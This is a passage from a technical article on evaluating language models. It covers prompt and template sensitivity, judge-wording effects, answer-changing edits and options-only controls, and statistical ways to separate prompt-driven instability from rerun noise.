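The last column is a demanding measure in one way, because one change in 12 replies is enough to fail a question. A typical pair of templates disagrees much less often. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters and here treats each template as a rater. If κ is its value and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, the average agreement between two templates is

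P = κ + (1 − κ)Pₑ.

With only right and wrong as categories, the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is at least 0.5. On GPQA Diamond, κ was 0.67, so two templates agreed on at least about 83.5% of questions. On ARC-Challenge, κ was 0.77. If Gemma-2 got about 90% of the sampled ARC questions right, Pₑ was 0.82 and the observed agreement, P, was about 96%. Switching templates would then change whether the model was right on about 4% of the ARC questions and up to 16.5% of the GPQA questions.

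The measure is also lenient in that it doesn't count changes from one wrong option to another. All the models used greedy decoding, which should limit chance variation, but without a rerun baseline it's unclear how much of the remaining instability was due to chance.

The rankings also remained uncertain on GPQA Diamond, the hardest multiple-choice benchmark, where the four open-weight models had a rank correlation of 0.50 even when the judge scored the replies. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 when they include the commercial models, but adding models of clearly different ability makes any ranking look more stable. *Brittlebench* also reports evidence against their general conclusion, since frontier models were sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller ones.

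### Judges depend on wording too

A judge is itself a language model with a prompt that someone has to write. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's prompt fixed for each benchmark, so it could not directly cause differences between templates. But another evaluator might word it differently and get different scores for the same replies.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. They kept each item the same and changed the instruction, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" To isolate the effect of rewording, they compared each judge's agreement with itself across the two instructions to its agreement when it received the same prompt twice. Averaged over judges, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual correctness, which required a yes or no, and by 18.1 points on the coherence of summaries,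 which required a rating from 1 to 5. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, agreement on coherence fell by only 7.4 points.

The researchers present the study partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, but it uses a different task. Its judges had to decide whether a statement was true without seeing a correct answer, which is harder than comparing a reply with an answer key. The researchers also did not have people or independent models confirm that both instructions in each pair require exactly the same judgment.

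*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case at issue, because some of its judges compared an answer with a reference. Five models judged each item under five versions of the instruction. With identical prompts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.47 for correctness, ranging from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80 across the tasks they were given.

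The wording of the judge's prompt also affected the ranking of the models it graded. On SQuAD v2, a later version of the reading benchmark, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. The test covered only four models and 100 samples per task, so small differences in score could easily change the order. The judges also rated correctness on a five-point scale, and the coherence results in *JudgeSense* suggest that a choice between match and no match would have been more stable.

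Hua and colleagues' own data give some evidence that the choice of judge can matter. The standard deviation across templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged the replies and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it is several times the variation they report for Gemma-2 under either judge.

For questions with a known answer, it is reasonable to extract the model's answer by rule where the reply's form is clear and send only the remaining replies to a judge. The judge should see the answer key and decide only whether the reply matches it. Repeating the judgments with a reworded judge prompt shows how much they depend on the wording. People can then check the replies whose correctness differs between templates, since those determine the result of an invariance test.

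### A model that does best without a template

A template can matter a lot to a base model, one not yet trained to be a chat assistant. An example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it and its 7-billion-parameter version on MATH500, a selection of 500 competition problems. The accuracies are percentages.

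| What the model received | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples and the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| The template of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |

Qwen's template adds chat markers and asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The other template, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and requires separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. These templates change more than the wording, so the comparison is not a strict invariance test. The direction of the effect is surprising, since one would expect a request for reasoning to help with mathematics.

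Liu and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. The Qwen2.5-Math models' training data included question-answer pairs, and the researchers hypothesize that the developers joined each pair into one continuous text. A bare question would then resemble the start of such a text, and the model would continue with a solution. Adding chat markers or a description of a conversation would make the prompt less like the training text.

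A second experiment fits this explanation. The researchers gave base models questions without a template and had GPT-4o mini classify each reply as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often with a suitable template, as expected if they had mostly learned to continue ordinary documents.

This is still indirect evidence about training data that the researchers had not seen. Missing knowledge alone does not explain the 7B model's score of 0.0, because the same model solved 69% of the problems when given only the question. It may have written something other than a solution, reached the 3,000-token limit, or put its answer outside the part of the reply that was scored. Counting these outcomes separately for each template would show how much of the drop came from wrong mathematics.

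Even if the hypothesis is correct, the comparison of templates is not evidence that the MATH500 problems were in the training data. A model can learn the format of a question followed by its solution from other problems.

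## Changing or removing the question as a control

Rewording a question or changing its template doesn't change the correct answer, so a model can pass by giving the same reply every time. Two controls guard against this. In the first, the evaluator edits the question so that a different answer becomes correct, and checks whether the model gives it. The columns of the earlier two-by-two table are based on this control. In the second, the evaluator deletes the question, leaves the options, and checks how often the model still picks the correct one.

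### Editing an item so that its answer changes

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing one word changes the correct answer. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours traveling downstream from A to B in a 3 km/h current. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, so the return takes 144 / 12 = 12 hours. If "traveling" becomes "drifting," the boat moves only as fast as the current and covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, so the return takes 24 / 12 = 2 hours. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered 12 hours for both versions.

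An evaluator can make and score such an edit in five steps:

1. Choose an item that the model answers correctly in its original wording. Otherwise a wrong answer to the edited version says little about the edit.
2. Change as few words as possible, and make sure the new sentence is something a person might naturally write.
3. Work out the new answer without looking at any model's reply. A second person should confirm that it is the only reasonable answer and that the old one is now wrong. In a multiple-choice item, the new answer has to be among the existing options.
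4. Give the model both versions with the same template and the same scoring rule.
5. Record whether the reply to the edited version contains the new answer, the old answer, another answer or nothing readable.

For the drifting boat, the record would look like this:

| Reply | Recorded as | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | New answer | The edit changed the answer in the right way |
| 12 hours | Old answer | The edit had no effect on the final answer |
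| 8 hours | Another answer | The edit may have had an effect, but the model made a mistake |
| No final number | Unreadable | Nothing about the edit |

Accuracy on the edited items measures only how often the model gives the new correct answer. How often it returns the old answer matters just as much, because that is a different fault from missing the new answer through an arithmetic slip.

However, a model that gives the original answer to a changed question hasn't necessarily memorized that answer. In its reply to the drifting version, o1 again calculated the 144 km and divided by 12, so it applied the method for the usual problem instead of producing a stored number. It would have given the same answer if it had overlooked the word "drifting".

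The third step is the hardest. Yan and colleagues ruled out open-ended edits, such as asking how to cut a triangular cake into four pieces, because almost any answer would be acceptable. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but valid answer. This catches ambiguities that people overlook, but the finished puzzles depend partly on the models used to refine them, so it is safer to use models that will not be tested.

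### How far accuracy falls

For their benchmark, RoR-Bench, Yan and colleagues had 17 annotators collect simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly from brain-teaser collections, and edit them. The annotators had to change the wording as little as possible but make the original solution method useless, so changing only the numbers was not enough. In one original puzzle, two cars 300 km apart drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so the correct answer is that they never meet.

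Each model answered 158 pairs of text problems five times, and GPT-4o compared the replies with the answer key. On average, accuracy was 52 points lower on the edited problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Writing out a long chain of reasoning first made little difference on the edited problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8% without it and 25.1% with it.

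Of the 158 edited problems, 32 have no solution, and the models were especially bad at recognizing this. The best of them, o1, recognized it in only 13.8% of its attempts. Leaving these problems out would raise o1's score on the edited problems only from 29.9% to about 34%, so they don't account for the overall result.

The annotators picked original problems that leading models already handled well, which raised the original scores and somewhat exaggerates the drop. This is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points. A more serious limitation is that the judge marked each reply only as right or wrong. Yan and colleagues call the failures recitation, but they don't report how many of the wrong replies contained the old answer.

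*PHANTOM RECALL* has 149 edited versions of 25 well-known puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. On the edited versions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open-weight models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones from the same company, unlike on RoR-Bench. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

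Accuracy drops less on competition mathematics. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of 279 of the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark, a simple edit that left the original method usable and a hard edit that required a different one. On the hard edits, accuracy fell by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. These drops are probably smaller partly because RoR-Bench consists mostly of classic puzzles, whose standard solutions appear in many books and websites. Solutions to competition problems are less familiar, so a model may be less likely to repeat them when the question changes.

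### Could the model have taken the edit for a typing error?

A person who receives a familiar puzzle with one odd word may assume the word is a mistake and answer the puzzle the sender probably meant. A model that does the same has used the question's content to make a reasonable guess about what the user meant. Giving the original puzzle's answer would then be weak evidence that the model ignored the edit.

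A model can treat an edit to a question as a mistake and answer the original question instead. One puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* has three ants on the corners of a triangle and states that they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction." They can't collide, so the probability of a collision is 0. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random, and the probability is 3/4. One model wrote that it would interpret the phrase as picking a direction at random, and then answered 3/4. The phrase does read like a mistake, because a random pick needs more than one option.

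Yan and colleagues tested the objection by adding an instruction at the start of the prompt. It guaranteed that the problem contained no errors and told the model to follow its literal meaning. These are the accuracies in percent for five of their models:

| Model | Original | Original with guarantee | Edited | Edited with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
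| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 36.2 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

Even with the guarantee, models scored an average of 46.9 points lower on the edited problems than on the originals without it. Some models may therefore have lost about 10 points by assuming the edits were typing errors, but that would not explain most of the drop. The guarantee also made Gemini 2.0 Pro so literal that it refused to say whether a coin game was fair, because the problem had not defined fairness.

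Promising that a problem contains no errors could mislead a model on the 32 unsolvable problems by suggesting that a solution exists. But scores on these problems also rose, from 13.8% to 26.9% for o1. When the prompt also included a solved example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 went from 13.1% to 58.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3%. So GPT-4.5 could identify many of these problems as unsolvable but usually didn't without a hint.

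An edit can make a question ambiguous, as the English translation of the car problem shows. Cars that "travel in the opposite directions" could be driving toward each other, a reading noted in GPT-4.5's response. Yan and colleagues then wrote a version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west, and o1 still got it wrong. Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by preferring edits like replacing "traveling" with "drifting," which is an ordinary word for a boat's motion and is unlikely to be read as a mistake for "traveling."

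### Riddles without the trick

The edited problems might also just be harder. A good way to find out is to test people on both versions, as Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is just that Monday follows Sunday.

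Nine models answered each version ten times, and 100 people each answered six of the 60 questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

People found the edited riddles much easier, so greater difficulty in any ordinary sense can't explain the models' drop. Of the models' errors on the edited riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this error, so it isn't a general limit of language models, even those of early 2026. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have changed the scores.

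To look for a link with memory, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model's continuation matched the original riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the edited version (odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76 per standard deviation increase in the match). This is better evidence of interference from memory than a drop in accuracy alone. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude and did far better on the versions without the trick, so a model that remembers a riddle doesn't necessarily give the original answer when the riddle is changed.

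Some of the edits leave the old answer possible. For example, a cowboy who rides in on a horse named Sunday can still leave on a Monday, and the main scoring accepted that explanation as correct. Fascendini and colleagues also scored the replies against only the intended answers and reached the same conclusions. Still, an evaluator should replace such items, because an old answer that remains valid defeats the purpose of the control.

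### Separating old answers from new mistakes

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) sorted the wrong answers. They took short calculations from GSM8K solutions and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, reversing the digits or exchanging the plus sign for multiplication. The models received up to 512 solved examples of the new rule and, in some runs, a description of it. Each of five test sets had 405 problems.

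The replies fell into four groups: correct under the new rule, correct under ordinary arithmetic, wrong under both, and unreadable. With more examples, Qwen2.5-72B usually gave fewer answers that were correct under ordinary arithmetic and more that were correct under the new rule, but also more that were wrong under both. It had begun to apply the new rule but sometimes made mistakes, which a count of correct answers alone would not have shown.

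These results also show why the edit must make the old answer wrong. In one of the study's illustrations, the digits 1 and 2 trade places. The sum 123 + 10 then becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping the digits in the result gives 133, the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. The two answers matched in about 20% of the problems, so ordinary arithmetic alone would have scored about 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, scored 20.4% after 64 examples, while the general-purpose version scored 34.7%. The mathematics model's score is what one would expect if it had not learned the new rules at all.

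GPT-4o mini scored 71.4% when the prompt explained the rule and gave no examples, but only 47.2% when it gave 512 examples and no explanation. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples, scoring 87.2% compared with 83.7% with the explanation. A model that has to infer the rule may answer wrongly only because it failed to work the rule out, so the version with the explanation is a better test of whether the model follows the prompt.

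### Paraphrases and edits on the same questions

Few studies apply both a paraphrase and an answer-changing edit to the same items. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. They wanted to know whether models can solve arithmetic problems before writing out any reasoning, so they had to rule out that the models remembered the answers. They used MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

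They kept only the problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. One version of each problem reworded and reordered the text, and another changed a single number so that the answer should change. A paraphrase counted as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. An edited problem counted as a match if any of ten attempts gave the old answer. The English results, in percent, were as follows:

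| Model | Paraphrase solved, no reasoning | Paraphrase solved, with reasoning | Old answer after edit, no reasoning | Old answer after edit, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70 | 100 | 31 | 25 |
| 14B | 86 | 100 | 27 | 16 |
| 32B | 81 | 99 | 32 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recalculate. With reasoning, the models solved almost every reworded problem, which supports this conclusion.

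Two features of the method inflate the old-answer rates. First, about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before, so the old answer was correct on those. If the 32B model always gave it there, its rate on the properly edited problems would be about 11% with reasoning and 24% without. Second, a problem counted if any one of ten attempts matched the old answer. If every problem had a 4% chance of producing the old answer on each attempt, the rate would be about 34%.

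The rule of ten attempts also makes the paraphrase results without reasoning hard to interpret. A model that solved a problem once in ten tries by luck could easily miss it in the next ten, even with the same wording. This probably explains some of the 14% to 30% of paraphrases that the models missed.

More importantly, the analysis doesn't report how often the models gave the new answer. A model that avoids the old answer may have recalculated correctly or produced some other wrong number. RoR-Bench, by contrast, counts new answers but not old ones. Both studies could have recorded both counts without further runs, which would show whether the models gave the new answer or merely abandoned the old one. Some of the other wrong numbers may be arithmetic slips, as with the renumbered GSM8K problems.

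### What the options give away

In the second control, the evaluator removes the question, leaves the options and the rest of the template unchanged, and asks the model to choose. A fair comparison for the model's score is the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from three multiple-choice datasets and gave four models only the answer options. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, by up to 33 percentage points. On such benchmarks, models could earn part of their score without the question.

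Models that answer well from the options alone may still use the question when they see it. They rely on the options when the question is removed because they have nothing else to go on. Similarly, a student who can guess well from the options will still read the question on a real exam, because it makes the answer more certain.

Suppose a model scores 80% with the question and 50% without it. On at least 30 of every 100 items, it was right only when it had the question, so the question made the difference there, apart from chance variation. For the other 50 correct answers, the model may have used the question, the options or both. The score without the question therefore puts an upper limit on the options' contribution but doesn't measure it.

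A contrast set can pair questions that have the same options but different correct answers, so a model that looks only at the options must get at least one question in each pair wrong. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built an 820-question contrast set from existing commonsense datasets and tested 12 models on it. They found no sign that the models relied on the options-only shortcut when they could also see the question.

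This is a good answer to the claim that high scores come mainly from the options, but a model could still use the options on particular questions it finds difficult. The benchmark also remains flawed, because a model that doesn't know the subject can still gain points from badly written options, and its score will overstate what it knows.

### Surface cues and guessed questions

A model can choose the correct option without seeing the question for two reasons. The option may stand out, for example because it is the longest or the only one with a qualification such as "usually." Or the model may infer the question from the options. Given Cardiff, Swansea, Newport and Wrexham, many people would guess that the question asks for the capital of Wales and choose Cardiff, which requires some knowledge of Wales.

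BenchMarker (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, treats surface cues in the options and guessing the question from the options as separate explanations for correct answers given without the question. The distinction matters because only surface cues let a model succeed without relevant knowledge, and because the two faults need different repairs. An editor can shorten an option that is too long, but preventing readers from guessing the question requires options that would fit several questions equally well.

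To tell whether a model inferred the missing question or relied on a surface cue, an evaluator can ask it to write down what the question was. If it writes something close to the real question and picks the option that answers it, it probably inferred the question. If it writes something unrelated and still picks the correct option, a surface cue is more likely. A model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it chose, so the evaluator should also remove the suspected cue and test again.

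### One item under four conditions

The earlier question about the capital of Wales shows how the controls fit together when the options are (A) London, (B) Cardiff, (C) Edinburgh and (D) Belfast. All four are capitals, so someone who sees only the options can guess that the question asks for a capital, but not which country it names. Changing "Wales" to "Scotland" keeps the question normal and changes the correct answer from Cardiff to Edinburgh, which is already an option.

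The last four columns show what four imaginary models would answer.

| Condition | What the model sees | Uses the question | Chooses from the options | Recalls the published answer | Thrown off by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Which city is the capital of Wales?" and the options | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Paraphrase | "Which of these cities is the Welsh capital?" and the options | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff | London |
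| Content change | "Which city is the capital of Scotland?" and the options | Edinburgh | Cardiff | Cardiff | Edinburgh |
| Question removed | Only the options | Any of the four | Cardiff | Any of the four | Any of the four |

The original wording doesn't distinguish between these models, and the paraphrase identifies only the one that depends on wording. If the evaluator also reorders the options, the second model's replies will show whether it is choosing the word "Cardiff" or the letter B.

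One item proves little, because a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting the first three conditions right. Over 1,000 items, this would happen about 16 times. The evaluator therefore needs many items, and should report both the accuracy in each condition and how often each combination of answers occurs.

The third model shows why both controls are needed. It gives its remembered answer when the question is paraphrased but not when it sees only the options, so it passes the options-only test. Only changing Wales to Scotland shows that the model wasn't using the name of the country.

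## Measuring instability against chance variation

An evaluator who runs a benchmark under several wordings has to summarize thousands of replies in a few numbers. Different measures suit different purposes, but any measure of instability has to be compared with how much the replies vary when the same wording is rerun.

### What each measure is for

| Measure | Definition | What an evaluator can learn from it |
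|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones | Whether the change makes the model worse on average |
| Correctness-flip rate | Share of items that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right | How often the wording decides whether the model is right |
| Answer agreement | Share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, right or wrong | How often the wording changes the answer at all |
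| Worst-case accuracy | Share of items that the model gets right under every wording tested | How many items a user can rely on regardless of phrasing |
| Spread | Highest accuracy minus lowest accuracy across templates | How far a published score could depend on the template |

Spread is a better measure for templates than for paraphrases of individual questions, because the same template applies to every item. The third paraphrase of one question has no particular connection to the third paraphrase of another, so accuracy on "paraphrase 3" is just accuracy on an arbitrary group of paraphrases.

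Worst-case accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly under every wording, falls as the evaluator adds wordings. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording of an item correctly, and the answers are independent, it has a 77% chance of getting all the wordings right with five wordings and a 60% chance with ten. The figure therefore can't be interpreted without the number of wordings. Some studies instead use the term for accuracy under the single worst template, which is usually higher and never lower.

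### A drop of 3 points on 500 items

Suppose a model answers 500 items in their original wording and again after a paraphrase, with these results:

| | Right after paraphrase | Wrong after paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong originally | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Accuracy drops 3 points, from 80% to 77%. The flip rate is (40 + 25) / 500 = 13%, and worst-case accuracy over the two wordings is 360 / 500 = 72%. The table shows only that answer agreement is between 72% and 87%, because the model may have given different wrong answers to some of the 75 items it got wrong both times.

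McNemar's test checks whether a drop like this could be due to chance. It uses only the 65 items that flipped, since the other 435 contribute equally to both scores. If the paraphrases made the items neither harder nor easier on average, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 225 / 65 ≈ 3.46.

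This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the paraphrases may have had no average effect or may have lowered the model's score by 6 points.

The test detects only an average effect, so 60 flips in each direction would give a statistic of 0. The statistic also grows with the number of items, so it is a poor measure of effect size. *Brittlebench* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on 83,870 questions. The model answered 3,413 questions correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 only without it. The statistic was 788, although accuracy differed by only 2.3 percentage points.

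### Running the identical prompt again

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and so how much its replies vary between runs. Even greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, can give different replies to the same prompt, because the software that runs the model doesn't always do exactly the same calculations.

Suppose that running the original prompt again flips the answers to 50 of the 500 items (10%). The paraphrase flipped 65, only 15 more. Most of those 65 flips therefore aren't evidence that the wording affected the answer, and the evaluator can't identify the others from one run of each prompt.

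A small excess over the rerun baseline can still reflect sizable effects on individual items. Let p be the model's chance of answering an item correctly in the original wording and q its chance after the paraphrase. Two runs of the original differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the paraphrase with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

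(p − q)².

The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared difference between the two wordings' chances of success. If both wordings have a rerun baseline of 10%, an excess of 3 percentage points corresponds to a typical difference of √0.03 ≈ 0.17. 500 items are too few to measure such an excess well. Its standard error would be about 2 points if the two flip rates were independent, so several runs of each wording would be better than one.

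*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports such repeated runs for four models on about 400 questions from SimpleQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had seven wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. By the formula above, this means the chance of a correct answer typically differed by about 33 percentage points between wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness had little room to vary.

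With greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same prompt differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%, so wording mattered well beyond chance for these models. But even a low rate of change between reruns adds up when each question has several wordings. In a greedy rerun of 902 GSM8K questions, 1.2% to 2.3% of the paraphrases changed between right and wrong, and the number of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions.

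### Several paraphrases of each item

If each of the 500 items has five paraphrases, the 2,500 answers are not independent, just as with the many versions of each GSM-Symbolic problem. Suppose the correlation between two paraphrases of the same item is 0.6. The 2,500 answers are then worth about

2,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 735

independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

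Resampling by item, which keeps all the answers to an item together, avoids this mistake. Długosz and colleagues used the same bootstrap alongside their mixed model for GSM-Symbolic, but resampled templates instead of items. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. The method also works for measures without a simple formula, such as worst-case accuracy, and for the difference between a flip rate and its rerun baseline.

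The right unit to resample depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. *Brittlebench* resamples its six multiple-choice benchmarks rather than individual items, so its intervals show how much the results might change with a different selection of benchmarks. Six is a small sample, so the intervals can be wide. Adding characters around the prompts lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but the interval runs from 0 to 10.9.

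### Splitting the variance between items and prompts

A model's answers can vary in correctness because some items are harder than others, or because the same item gets a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another. *Brittlebench* separates the two. Let aᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and ā the average of these shares. Every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), so the variance of all the answers is ā(1 − ā), and the variance within item i is aᵢ(1 − aᵢ). Then

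ā(1 − ā) = Var(aᵢ) + mean of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

The two sides are equal because Var(aᵢ) is the mean of aᵢ² minus ā², and the last term is ā minus the mean of aᵢ², so they add up to ā − ā². Var(aᵢ) is the item part, and the last term is the prompt part. The prompt share, which the researchers call brittleness, is the prompt part divided by the total.

Take four items under four wordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

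| Answers | aᵢ | aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| 1100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

Nine of the 16 answers are right, so ā = 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.246. The prompt part is 0.4375 / 4 = 0.109, and the prompt share is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

Suppose the answers are 1111, 1111, 1111 and 1110. The model gets 15 of 16 right, but the prompt share is 0.047 / 0.059 = 80%. The share is high because the items hardly differ in difficulty, so the disagreement created by one wrong answer makes up most of a very small variance. The prompt part is less than half as large as before. An evaluator should therefore report the prompt share beside accuracy, and preferably the prompt part as well. The prompt part is half the rate at which two randomly drawn wordings of an item differ in correctness.

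A model that guesses can have a high prompt share too. If it picks one of four options at random every time, all items are equally difficult for it, and nearly all the variance falls within items.

The full version of the formula has a third part for variation between runs of the same prompt. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so its prompt part includes this variation, and it therefore describes that part as an upper bound. In the 500-item example, if an evaluator ran the original prompt twice and treated the runs as two wordings, a flip rate of 10% at 80% accuracy would produce a prompt part of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 and a total of 0.16. The prompt share would be about 16%, even though the wording had not changed.

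### Typos, padding, additions and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* tests four kinds of prompt change. The first alters words through typing errors, missing function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words. The second adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. The third adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the question. The table shows original accuracy in percent, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change of each kind. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

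| Model | Original | Altered words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and Llama-3.1-8B improved by 2 to 3 points. The researchers mention one possible reason, which is that a language model tends to put questions into more standard English.

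Altering words lowered scores more, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because that group contains six changes and each of the others three, which alone makes its worst result likely to be lower. The changes were also heavy. By default, each word had a 50% chance of receiving typing errors. A model judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer, but a question can keep all its information and still be harder to read. The study reports no results for people on the altered questions, so it's unclear how much of the drop is specific to language models.

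Sometimes the altered text breaks the answer. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, altering words reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 1%. The model copied the broken spacing into its code, which then failed to run even when the logic was right.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by at least 3.5 points under all 12 changes other than padding. Even extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model in the main experiment lost more than 1.1 points from that change. This oddly uniform loss could partly come from a difference between the runs, such as in the settings or scoring, rather than from the changes to the prompts. Running the original prompts again alongside the altered ones would have helped rule this out.

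Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not much more stable. Under the three most harmful kinds of word change, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

The prompt share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models already have similar knowledge of the material and differ mainly in how well they handle prompt changes. GPQA is much harder, so guessing is at least as plausible an explanation there.

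### How much a ranking has to change to count

*Brittlebench* reports that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This analysis excluded the two commercial models. The figure counts any change in the ranking, even two neighboring models trading places, which still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Paraphrases mostly produced small changes, with an average correlation with the original ranking between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds tested. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks could reorder the models considerably, with an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.67.

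Some of the small changes may be due to chance. Several of the models had average scores only 2 or 3 points apart, and only repeated runs would show how often the ranking changes with identical prompts.

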